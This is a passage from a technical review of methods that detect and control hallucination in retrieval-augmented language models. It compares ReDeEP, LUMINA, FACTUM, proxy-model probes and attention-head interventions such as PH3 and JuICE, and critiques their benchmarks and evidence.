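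A bigger problem is that scores measuring something else could also pass these tests. A score based on swapping the document should be higher when there is a relevant document to swap, so the first test is easy to pass. The two comparisons between tasks depend on assumptions about which task needs more memory or more of the document. Removing the document also makes the rest of an answer harder to predict, so a measure of difficulty would probably rise in the third test too.

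Researchers already use a similar measure as an indicator of difficulty: prediction depth, the layer after which the model's top choice stops changing. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, compared prediction depth for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using five models and a corrected version of the logit lens. Wrong answers tended to settle later in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and test, but the correlation between depth and error exceeded 0.3 in only 27. Late settling is therefore associated with error even when no document is involved, though usually weakly.

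Questions about well-known facts could help distinguish memory use from difficulty. A model that names the capital of France without a document must use its memory, but the question is easy, so a measure of memory use should be high and a measure of difficulty should be low. Yeh and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't run their four tests on ReDeEP's scores, ECS and PKS, so the results don't show that LUMINA's scores are more valid.

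### LUMINA on the benchmarks

Yeh and colleagues compared LUMINA with eight methods. The table shows its AUC alongside those of ReDeEP and the uncertainty measure length-normalised entropy:

| Test set | Model | LUMINA | Entropy | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.727 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.857 | 0.768 | 0.806 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.750 |
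| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.762 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-7B | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.677 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-13B | 0.917 | 0.783 | 0.765 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.787 |

LUMINA's lead over ReDeEP on HalluRAG is large, but for Llama-2-7B plain entropy does almost as well as LUMINA. The 20 hallucinated and 59 faithful answers form 1,180 pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer. LUMINA orders 1,080 of these pairs correctly, entropy 1,074 and ReDeEP 799. The six-pair difference between LUMINA and entropy is far too small to show that measuring document and memory use helps. LUMINA has a clearer lead over entropy for the other two models, but those test sets contain even fewer hallucinated answers.

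On RAGTruth, ReDeEP slightly outperforms LUMINA for Llama-3-8B, and Focus, another uncertainty method, beats LUMINA for Mistral-7B with an AUC of 0.780. The Llama-3-8B result is uncertain because the paper reports 0.745 in the main comparison but 0.770 in the test of the memory score's two parts, for what seems to be the same LUMINA detector. The higher figure would put LUMINA ahead.

These experiments also provide most of the Llama-2-13B results missing from Sun and colleagues' comparison. Perplexity scores 0.454, SelfCheckGPT 0.455 and length-normalised entropy 0.768. All three score below ReDeEP's 0.806, so the duplicated figures for these methods probably didn't change the ranking.

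The mix of tasks probably helps LUMINA, as it helps other detectors. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, compared with summaries, business overviews had higher memory scores and answers to questions had lower document scores. Llama-2-7B also hallucinates most often in overviews and least often in summaries, so these differences could raise the pooled AUC even if they don't help detect hallucinations within any one task. When GPT-5 sorted 50 of LUMINA's misses, it attributed 64% to the generally low scores of summaries. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating each task separately, but their main results pool the tasks.

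### How far to trust the logit lens

PKS and LUMINA's memory score both use the logit lens to read the network's middle layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, and that this bias lasts until the end of the network. The tuned lens, the corrected version that Kim and colleagues used, adds a small trained transformation for each layer and predicts the next token much better than the logit lens.

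The readings are worst in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the lens's top choices there come mostly from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. This is probably because the choices are close to arbitrary and most of the vocabulary lies outside that group.

LUMINA's memory score limits this problem by weighting each layer by its number. In a model with 32 layers, the first eight have 7% of the total weight. But bias in the middle and later layers can still distort the score. If the lens underrates names, for example, every name will appear to settle in a late layer, and an answer full of restaurant names will get a high memory score whether or not the model used its memory.

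PKS may be less affected because it compares two readings separated by a single feed-forward layer, so some of the bias cancels out. Sun and colleagues also found the clearest differences in later layers, where the lens works better. But one version of their detector uses 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, including most of those where the readings are least reliable.

Another problem with PKS, which a better lens wouldn't fix, is that it depends on how certain the prediction already was. Suppose a layer raises the score of "Taiwan" relative to "Germany" by 1.12. If the two were equally likely, the probability of "Taiwan" rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and PKS is 0.035. If "Taiwan" already had a probability of 0.97, it rises to 0.99 and PKS is only 0.003. PKS differs more than tenfold even though the layer changes the relative score by the same amount.

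Even a perfect logit lens reading wouldn't show whether a change came from the model's memory or from the document. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as correlational, not causal.

### Scoring citations with FACTUM

In January 2026, Dassen and colleagues published FACTUM, a method for detecting wrong citations that avoids the logit lens. They gave Llama models up to 15 documents and asked for reports in which sentences end with a citation such as "[Source: 1]". A citation counts as hallucinated if the cited document doesn't support the sentence, even if another document does. FACTUM calculates four scores at the digit that identifies the source.

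The context alignment score resembles ECS, but it averages the vectors of all the document tokens, weighted by attention, instead of only those a head attends to most.

The second score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the first token of the input, which researchers call an attention sink. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the sink helps the model combine information over long inputs.

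The other two scores use the vectors that the attention heads and the feed-forward network add to the residual stream in each layer:

$$\text{PFS}^l=\lVert v_{\text{ffn}}^l\rVert,\qquad \text{PAS}^l=\frac{v_{\text{attn}}^l\cdot v_{\text{ffn}}^l}{\lVert v_{\text{attn}}^l\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{ffn}}^l\rVert}$$

The parametric force score (PFS) is the length of the feed-forward update. The pathway alignment score (PAS) shows whether the updates from the attention heads and the feed-forward network point the same way. If the heads add (3, 4) and the feed-forward network adds (4, −3), the force is 5 and the alignment is 0. If the feed-forward network adds (−3, −4), the force is still 5 but the alignment is −1, because the feed-forward update cancels what the heads added.

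The data contain 301 citations from Llama-3.2-3B, 93 of them hallucinated, and 572 from Llama-3.1-8B, 107 of them hallucinated. For each score, the method condenses the values from different heads and layers into one number, such as the slope across layers. A classifier then uses the four resulting numbers. Dassen and colleagues processed rebuilt versions of ECS and PKS in the same way and measured these AUCs:

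| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, no classifier | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| ECS and PKS, logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| ECS and PKS, best of three classifiers | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Context alignment and feed-forward force, logistic regression | 0.676 | 0.677 |
| All four FACTUM scores, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.737 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 37.5% comes from comparing 0.737 with 0.536 on the larger model. The gap is smaller when ECS and PKS use their best classifier, and it is only 0.047 for the smaller model. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the model, needs no training and nearly matches context alignment and feed-forward force combined on the larger model. FACTUM's advantage there comes mostly from adding the attention sink and pathway alignment scores.

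The detector is still far from reliable. Using all four scores, it catches 69% of the larger model's wrong citations, but only a third of the citations it flags are wrong.

The 0.536 is also little evidence of how well ReDeEP performs its original task, because here each of its two scores is a single number computed at a single citation digit. ECS seems especially unsuited to this, because the vector for a "2" in a citation doesn't have to resemble the vectors of the words that support the sentence.

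### Whether strong feed-forward updates are harmful

Correct citations had stronger feed-forward updates than wrong ones in both models, with all three classifiers. Dassen and colleagues conclude that memory can help by confirming what the document states. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' account of the later feed-forward layers.

FACTUM isn't a direct refutation, because the tasks are too different. A source's number appears only in the prompt, so the model can't have memorised that the right document is number 2. A strong feed-forward update at that digit therefore can't be an ordinary case of a memorised fact overriding the document. Memory might still influence the sentence before the citation, but FACTUM doesn't measure the layers there.

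The measures also differ because a long update doesn't always change the prediction much. If the document and the model's memory agree, a feed-forward layer could add a long vector that favours the token already most likely to come next. PFS would then be high and PKS low. This would fit both Dassen and colleagues' result and Sun and colleagues' finding that faithful answers to questions the model could answer from memory had a low PKS.

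Chlenski and colleagues provide indirect support for separating length from effect. When they removed sentences from a prompt, the distance the final vector moved was largely consistent across open models, but the distance it moved towards one answer or the other was much less consistent. Most changes had little effect on the answer.

Document length may also matter. Singh and colleagues found that, in all seven of their proxies, the size of feed-forward outputs was among the signals that reversed direction on longer documents. They think longer sources make a model rely more on context and less on memory. Dassen and colleagues used up to 15 documents at once, so their result could partly reflect long inputs. Lu and colleagues found that one of TPA's signals changes direction between two sizes of Llama-2, which is another reason not to expect a universal rule.

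The labels are a further weakness. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each document supported its citation. Two people checked 100 of its decisions, and their agreement with it averaged 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with each other at 0.71, so the judge did about as well as a person. But only 50 of the checked citations came from the larger model. At that model's error rate, about nine of them would be wrong, too few to show how often the judge wrongly rejects a citation.

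Dassen and colleagues also argue that correct citations work differently in larger models. In the 3B model, the attention and feed-forward updates were more aligned for correct citations. In the 8B model, logistic regression linked correct citations to less alignment, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as a shift from agreement to specialisation. But the other two classifiers still linked them to more alignment. The evidence for this shift is weak because it comes from only two models and the direction of the 8B result depends on the classifier.

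Sun and colleagues' claim concerns PKS in certain later layers during ordinary answers, which FACTUM didn't test. Dassen and colleagues can argue that strong feed-forward activity isn't harmful in general, since it accompanied correct citations in both of their models. Both claims could be true. Testing them would require measuring PFS and PKS on the same answers, with human labels and documents of different lengths.

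### When a different model detects the error

Proxy models detect errors in another model's answers well, even though their internal activity cannot have caused those errors. At least part of the signal must therefore come from a mismatch between the answer and the document, which the proxy's activations reflect when it processes them.

Tan and colleagues interpret their proxy model's scores as measures of reliance on the document and on memory. They assume that an answer based on the document should depend more on context than on memory in any model, so any model's internals can be used to judge it. Singh and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that hallucination depends on how well an answer matches its source, whichever model wrote it. The success of proxies supports the weaker assumption, but it doesn't show that the model that wrote the answer relied on memory.

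When a proxy model reads another model's text, its feed-forward layers can respond to an error they had no part in producing. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2 models news articles followed by sentences that GPT-4.1-mini had written, some with invented details. A linear probe on the Gemma-2 models' activations at the final full stop identified the unsupported sentences with an F1 of up to 0.99. On stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, the F1 was 0.75 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

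When O'Neill and colleagues traced the probe's score back through that model, they found that three feed-forward layers contributed most of it, while individual attention heads contributed close to zero. High feed-forward activity on hallucinated text could therefore be partly a reaction to the error. The news result is probably too optimistic, because they told GPT-4.1-mini to invent the details, and such sentences may be easier to recognise than natural errors.

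The same direction also seems to track repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million stretches of unrelated text, repeated phrases and formulaic language consistently scored lowest. The probe may therefore partly measure how much a sentence repeats earlier text, much as ECS may partly measure quotation.

A similar problem can arise when a model's internals are used to judge its own answers. Sun and colleagues define a token's ECS and PKS at the position where that token is already part of the input and the model is predicting the next one, so a wrong word the model has just written can affect its own scores. LUMINA takes its scores from the position before the word appears, so that word can't affect them, although the earlier words of the answer still can.

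If the scores measured how much the model that wrote an answer relied on memory, they should detect hallucinations better when computed from that model's internals than from another model's. Yeh and colleagues found no consistent advantage. When LUMINA ran on Llama-2-7B instead of Llama-3-8B, it detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers about as well or better. The writing model's internals may still contain extra information. A better test would combine both models' scores on the same answers and check whether detection improves.

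O'Neill and colleagues found some evidence that such a signal can also affect what a model writes. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B and added its direction to the same model at the start of summaries, which raised the hallucination rate to 86%. Adding the opposite direction gave a rate of 35% but made 84% of summaries repetitive. The direction may therefore control how much the model repeats text more than how much it relies on the document.

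Proxies also give only limited evidence of why another model gave an answer. Chlenski and colleagues compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One model's log-odds typically explained 72% of the variation in another's. When a sentence was removed, the effect on one model explained only 45% of the variation in the effect on another, and when a word was removed, 17%. Much of the agreement on log-odds came from models choosing the same answer, and among questions with the same correct answer, the gap between 72% and 45% mostly disappeared.

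A proxy does better when one sentence clearly decides the answer. For the third of questions where Qwen2.5-14B found the strongest support in a single sentence, it correctly identified, 82% of the time, the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence with the most word overlap gave 63%. For the remaining questions, Qwen's success rate was 47%. All the questions were yes-or-no, so the figures may not carry over to long answers.

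### Whether ECS mostly measures text similarity

Attention affects the chunk version of ECS only through the choice of document chunks, so this version may be little more than an ordinary text-similarity score, which needs no access to the language model.

The obvious baseline would compare each answer chunk with the most similar document chunk, ignoring attention, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues report it. Without it, we can't tell how much the attention heads contribute to the chunk version's AUC of 0.71 for Llama-2-7B with ECS alone.

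Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested text similarity. One of his scores is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the BGE embeddings of the whole answer and any document. He set thresholds to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers and measured how many faithful answers they wrongly flagged. When the hallucinated answers were ones he had swapped in from other questions, a combination of BGE similarity and two other text-comparison scores flagged no faithful answers. On 300 RAGTruth examples, the same combination flagged 88% of faithful answers, barely better than flagging 95% of all answers at random.

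BGE similarity alone did no better on HaluEval, a set of ChatGPT answers with subtle errors, where it flagged every faithful answer as hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 7% of them, but caught only 67% of the hallucinated answers. Whole-answer similarity therefore seems to miss many errors that a language model can find by comparing the claims.

This result could help ReDeEP's case, because if text similarity barely works on RAGTruth, the 0.71 must come from something else, such as the chunks that the attention heads select. But Sinha's test doesn't establish this, because he compared whole answers instead of chunks, mixed answers from six models and reported one threshold instead of an AUC. His "ReDeEP-style" method, which also flagged every faithful answer on HaluEval, only compares attention to the document with attention to the answer, leaving out PKS and the cosine in ECS.

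A proper comparison would calculate ECS on the RAGTruth test answers, separately for each model and task, with three choices of document chunk: the one a head attends to most, the most similar one and a random one. If ECS detected hallucinations no better with the most-attended chunk than with the other two, chunk-level ECS would measure text similarity and not how the model uses the document.

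## Switching components off when document and memory disagree

A component's score can be higher in hallucinated answers even if the component didn't cause any of them. To find out what a component does, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. They usually put a false fact in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and ask for the capital. If the model answers "Rome", it followed the document, and if it answers "Paris", it used its memory.

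The researchers run the same prompt normally and again with one component rescaled. The effect on an answer *y*, averaged over prompts *x*, is

$$\Delta(y)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(y\mid x,\ \text{component}\times\alpha)-P(y\mid x)\big]$$

Setting α to 0 removes the component. Suppose "Rome" normally has a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3, and removing one head changes these to 0.2 and 0.7. The effect is −0.4 for "Rome" and +0.4 for "Paris".

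Because the prompt is identical in both runs, differences in task, length or wording can't explain the change, as they could when researchers compared faithful answers with hallucinated ones. But the effect includes any changes the removal causes in later layers, and removing a component can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. If "Paris" becomes less likely without a head, the answer depended on that head for this prompt, but the head may not store the fact.

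Like NQ-Swap, these experiments create knowledge conflicts by giving the model a false document. Their results apply to RAG hallucination only if the same components control whether the model uses the document or its memory when the document is correct.

### Scaling a single head

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as one saying that the capital of Poland is London. They searched the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b for ones that favoured one answer over the other. For each head, they calculated how much its output directly raised the score of "Warsaw" and subtracted how much it raised the score of "London".

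One head in layer 15 consistently pushed the model towards the memorised capital. Yu and colleagues tried different scaling factors for this head on 200 examples and settled on −0.7. The negative sign turns the head's push towards "Warsaw" into a weaker push away from it, which goes further than switching the head off. Over all the prompts, the share of answers giving the planted capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share giving the memorised one fell from 43% to 4%. Before the change, the model used its memory more often for countries mentioned frequently in its training text, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

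Strengthening the same head was much less effective, raising the share of memorised answers to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers may also need to change, since other work links them to stored facts.

Weakening the head may have made the model repeat the whole sentence from the prompt, including the city, so the head may do something other than choose between two capitals. Before the intervention, 13% of the answers began with "The capital of [country] is", and afterwards 91% did. Of the answers with that opening, 92% gave the planted capital. Many of the original answers named neither city and only repeated the country.

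The effect also didn't transfer to other kinds of facts. When Yu and colleagues used the same head and scaling factor on CounterFact, a dataset that covers subjects such as companies and products, both the planted and memorised answers became less common and invalid answers increased. The head's weights mostly favour place names, which may explain why it works only for geography. However, another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect on capitals without clearly favouring place names.

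### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for larger groups of heads that would work across different kinds of facts. They first removed attention or feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL, about five neighbouring layers at a time. Removing early feed-forward outputs affected the answer a lot, but removing late ones had little or no effect. Attention in the middle and late layers was crucial at the last token, where the model predicts the answer.

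This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' account, in which late feed-forward layers add too much memorised knowledge. But the experiments differ. Jin and colleagues removed layers from an older model as it named capital cities, while Sun and colleagues measured PKS in longer answers from Llama-2-7B.

Jin and colleagues then blocked the last token's attention to particular words. When the model was answering "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the planted sentence made it less likely. So attention heads, and not only feed-forward layers, seem to retrieve memorised answers. They appear to do this by reading the vector for the country's name, to which early feed-forward layers may already have added information.

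To find out which heads favour each answer, they used path patching. They ran the original prompt and recorded every head's output, then did the same with "Rome" replaced by an unknown-word token. In a third run, they used the original prompt and kept every head at its original output except the one they were testing, which got its output from the altered prompt. The head's importance for using the document is

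$$S_c=\mathbb{E}\big[(P(a_c)-P(a_m))-(\tilde P(a_c)-\tilde P(a_m))\big]$$

*a* with the subscript *c* is the document's answer, *a* with the subscript *m* is the memorised answer, and *P* with a tilde is a probability in the third run. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3 in the original run, but "Rome" has 0.4 and "Paris" 0.5 in the third, the score is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. A negative score means that the head reduces the probability of the document's answer relative to the memorised one.

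Their method, PH3, removes the heads with the most negative scores, typically 5% of all heads, which is about 51 in Llama-2-7B. A separate scoring, which alters the country's name instead of the planted capital, finds the heads to remove when the aim is to favour memory. The table gives average results for eight models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B, on questions about capitals:

| Method | Document answers, when favouring the document | Memorised answers, when favouring memory |
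|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Written instruction | 85.3% | 20.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | 77.7% | not applicable |
| Removing heads chosen by gradient | 55.5% | 72.1% |
| PH3 | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| PH3 and instruction | 98.4% | not tested |

Contrastive decoding boosts tokens that become more likely when the model has the document. Like PH3, the gradient method removes heads, but it estimates their importance from how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's output. Its weaker results suggest that removing an arbitrary set of heads wouldn't work as well as PH3.

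Telling the model to use the given context worked almost as well as PH3 for favouring the document. Removing heads was clearly better only for favouring memory, where the instruction backfired. Newer models follow instructions better than most of these eight, so the instruction would probably compare better with PH3 today.

Jin and colleagues selected the heads using facts about capital cities and tested them on other facts, mostly with good results. But when they removed heads to make OPT-1.3B follow the document on questions about continents, the share of document answers fell from 80.8% to 44.1%. Memorised answers also fell, to 1.6%. The removal had damaged the model's ability to answer at all, and more than half of its answers matched neither source.

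Jin and colleagues also tested three models on 1,000 real Google questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of which was relevant. This is closer to ordinary RAG. Recall, which here measures whether the response contains the correct answer, rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points with PH3 and the written instruction together, 4.8 with PH3 alone and 2.4 with the instruction alone. Removing 5% of the heads instead of 3% reduced PH3's gain to 2.6 points, so the best percentage to remove for made-up conflicts may be too high for real questions. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how removing heads affects the model's other abilities.

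Which heads to remove depends on whether the model should favour the document or its memory. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, therefore tunes PH3 separately for each case.

### Heads that change roles

PH3 treats a head's role as fixed, so that a memory head favours the memorised answer whatever the document says. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by asking the same questions under three conditions:

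- **Clean:** The prompt contains no false information.
- **Substitution:** One sentence gives a false answer, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing".
- **Coherent:** A paragraph gives the false answer and supports it, for example by describing Beijing's landmarks as the heart of France.

The paper's experiment removed each layer of Gemma in turn, then only its attention module (all the heads in that layer), then only its feed-forward module, and measured the probability of the memorised answer. The paper calls the model Gemma-2b but gives it 26 layers. The original Gemma-2b has 18, so this was probably its successor, Gemma-2-2B.

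Removing almost any component made the correct memorised answer less likely in the clean condition and more likely with a coherent false paragraph. With one false sentence, the effect varied. Across the 26 layers, only six attention modules and one feed-forward module raised the memorised answer's probability in all three conditions when removed, and no whole layer did so.

The starting probabilities may explain much of this pattern. The memorised answer's probability is already very high in the clean condition and near zero with a coherent false paragraph, so most disruptions can only lower it in the first case and raise it in the second. A component could therefore appear to change roles even if removing it only makes the model less certain.

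The results for individual heads are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues selected the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in the substitution condition, then removed each of them in the coherent condition:

| Head | Document answer, one sentence | Document answer, paragraph | Memorised answer, one sentence | Memorised answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
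| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

When the document is one false sentence, removing any of these heads makes the model rely more on the document. That makes them memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition, although Li and colleagues call them context heads. When the document is the paragraph, removing either of the last two heads makes the model rely more on its memory instead. Removing both to make the model follow its documents could therefore backfire when the document is longer and more persuasive.

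The experiment doesn't show what makes the heads change roles. The paragraph is more coherent than the single sentence, but it is also longer, names Beijing three times instead of once and ends in a question-and-answer format. Repeating the false sentence three times without any explanation would show whether repetition alone is enough to change the heads' roles. The table also covers only four heads in one model, all tested on capitals.

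Li and colleagues call this mixing of roles "superposition". They argue that what a head does depends on the residual stream it receives, which earlier layers have changed.

### Why removing more heads can help less

If a head's role depends on its input, removing one head can change what later heads do. Li and colleagues tested this in the coherent condition by removing the heads that raised the memorised answer's probability most when removed individually. They selected the heads on a small set of examples and tested them on the rest:

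| Heads removed | Probability of the memorised answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Best one | 0.12 |
| Best three | 0.24 |
| Best ten | 0.14 |

Removing any one of the fourth to tenth heads had helped, but removing them all along with the first three lost almost half of the gain. This is a problem for PH3, which scores each head while keeping the others fixed, then removes many at once and lets the outputs of the remaining heads change.

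Li and colleagues' solution, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), first looks for heads that help when rescaled in every condition. It needs only four example questions, each in clean, substitution and coherent versions. For every head, it tries several positive and negative scaling factors and adds up the changes in the desired answer's probability. It discards heads that reduce this probability in any condition and keeps the best five for smaller models or ten for larger ones.

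JuICE then runs the prompt normally and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In a second run, it adds a multiple of each saved output to what the head produces this time:

$$h\leftarrow h+\beta\,h^{\text{saved}}$$

A positive β strengthens the head's original contribution, and a negative β works against it.

For example, suppose a head normally adds 2 to the score of the document's answer, but subtracts 1 after an earlier head is rescaled, which helps memory. Removing the head in a single run would bring its contribution to 0 and lose that help. JuICE instead uses the head's saved output from before any of the other changes, which is 2. With a β of −1, it subtracts that 2 from the current −1 to give −3, which favours memory more strongly.

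The second run adds computation, and the saved outputs take up memory. Li and colleagues expect only a slight effect on speed, but they acknowledge that the method may not suit uses where efficiency matters most.

### Results in both directions

To test whether JuICE could favour memory, Li and colleagues used six datasets on subjects such as capitals, athletes and company founders. They selected the heads using only examples about capitals. The table shows the average accuracy when a coherent paragraph gave a false answer. "Single run" selects heads the same way as JuICE but scales the heads' current outputs. PH3 selects its heads using 200 examples.

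| Model | No change | PH3 | Single run | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.8% | 62.3% | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Phi-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| StableLM 2 | 0.0% | 43.2% | 51.6% | 63.5% |

Llama-2-7B scores 82.5% when there is no false information, so JuICE removed almost all of the paragraph's effect. The model's accuracy on clean questions stayed at 82.2%. Running twice helped all six models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Both versions could use the same range of scaling factors, so the gap isn't simply because JuICE was allowed a larger change.

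For RAG, the more useful direction is favouring the document. Li and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, where the correct response is the altered answer in the passage:

| Model | No change | Contrastive decoding | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 38.7% | 56.9% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5% | 29.8% | 48.2% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.5% | 34.7% | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 17.1% | 41.0% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
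| Phi-2 | 24.8% | 41.1% | 24.6% | 30.1% |
| StableLM 2 | 10.4% | 37.0% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Average | 22.3% | 40.1% | 31.7% | 35.6% |

JuICE improved every model, but contrastive decoding did better on three of the six models and on average, and it doesn't require selecting attention heads. Even with JuICE, Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer only about a third of the time.

The paper reports that JuICE has the highest average for all six models in this direction, but only one of the five tasks in that average, NQ-Swap, includes retrieved passages. The other four come from Memo-Trap, which tests whether models follow instructions that conflict with familiar text. In one of these, the model must finish a well-known proverb with an unusual last word. JuICE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on this task from 24.5% to 75.4%, but Li and colleagues also used the task to select the heads.

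The contrastive decoding results for OLMo also seem to contain a copying error. On all four Memo-Trap tasks, they match the results for a written instruction to the decimal place. On NQ-Swap, the two methods score 41.0% and 11.2%, so they aren't equivalent. The correct Memo-Trap results could change the ranking for OLMo.

JuICE can favour either the document or the model's memory, and Li and colleagues leave that choice to the user. The choice is easy if the document is correct. But a search may return an outdated or misleading page, and making the model follow documents more closely would then make its answers worse.

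### A small model in which one head does both jobs

To show how one head could serve both memory and the document, Li and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers. The model has to recall facts from training, such as the capital of a country, and perform induction, which means continuing a pattern in the prompt. For example, if a query token was followed by "Rome" earlier in the prompt, the model should output "Rome" when that token appears again.

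The first head adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. This lets the second head find "Rome" by looking for whatever followed the query token earlier. The second head can also attend to "France" and output the memorised capital. When a prompt triggers both tasks, the model gives the document's answer if

$$e^{C_1}C_3>e^{C_2}C_4$$

and the memorised answer if the inequality goes the other way. The constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the document's answer and to the subject of the fact, while *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it raises the score of the matching output. Suppose *C*₁ is 2 and both *C*₂ and *C*₃ are 1. The document's side is then 7.4. If *C*₄ is 2, memory's side is 5.4 and the model answers "Rome", but if *C*₄ is 3, memory's side is 8.2 and it answers "Paris".

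This could explain why Yu and colleagues found more memorised answers for countries that appear often in training text, since repeating a fact in training could strengthen the constants that favour the memorised answer.

The small model also shows why removing both heads can fail. Without the first head, the second can no longer find the document's answer but can still recall the memorised one, so removing the second head too loses that answer. JuICE instead subtracts what the second head produced in the normal run, which was mostly the document's answer, and keeps the head's new output.

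Li and colleagues prove that such a model can do both tasks perfectly, and that training can produce the second head under simplified conditions, in which the first layer has already learned its part and attention is linear. The result shows that mixed heads are possible and could arise from ordinary training, but not that the heads in Gemma work this way. It also doesn't cover feed-forward layers, because the model has none.

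### Conflicts between two memorised facts

The late attention heads in these studies might not be specific to conflicts with a document. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicts in which both answers come from memory. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They then continued training four models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen3-4B, on the biographies. The conflicting answers ended up with nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL.

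Pham and colleagues also trained a clean copy of each model without the contradictions. They then copied attention outputs from the clean model into the same layer of the conflicted one, and counted how often the intended answer became the top choice when it hadn't been before. This worked in at most 27% of cases for GPT-2 XL, while copying activations worked in up to 70% for Qwen3-4B.

The attention layers with the largest effects were near the end of the network, even though the prompt contained neither of the conflicting answers. Late attention can therefore influence which of two memorised facts a model gives. This makes it less likely that a head which affects conflicts between a document and the model's memory is simply a "document" head.

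Changing enough heads might alter an answer no matter which ones were changed, so Pham and colleagues varied the share of heads they changed. Success rose steeply up to about 2% of the heads in Qwen3-4B and OPT-2.7B and 5% in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, then began to level off. It should have kept rising more steadily if every head had a similar effect, so the result suggests that relatively few heads have most of the influence. In GPT-2 XL, however, 5% is still about 60 heads, far more than the single head that Yu and colleagues scaled.

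Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much attention and feed-forward layers contributed to the conflicting answers. Attention contributed more, so they focused their interventions on it. Their interventions therefore don't rule out an important role for feed-forward layers.

Attention also matters for text that a model has memorised word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing attention heads reduced the reproduction of memorised text by 44% to 94% across three models. Removing different sets of heads had this effect, so this kind of memory seems to be spread across many heads. Repeating a memorised passage differs from choosing between a remembered fact and a document, but the result is another reason not to assume that attention handles the document while feed-forward layers handle memory.

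### ReDeEP's causal test

Sun and colleagues also tested whether copying heads and the later "Knowledge FFNs" contribute to hallucination in Llama-2-7B. They added noise to the attention scores of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five Knowledge FFNs by ten. As controls, they made the same changes to other heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers.

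The researchers gave the model answers from RAGTruth that annotators had judged faithful, rather than having it write new ones. They then measured the model's negative log-likelihood on these answers, which rises as the model gives the words in an answer lower probabilities. If a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its negative log-likelihood rises from 0.69 to 1.39.

Changing the copying heads or the Knowledge FFNs affected the likelihood of the faithful answers much more than changing the controls did. These components therefore matter for predicting faithful text, and the comparison with the controls makes it less likely that the effect is due to the components' position in the network. Sun and colleagues go further and conclude that the components have a significant causal relationship with RAG hallucinations.

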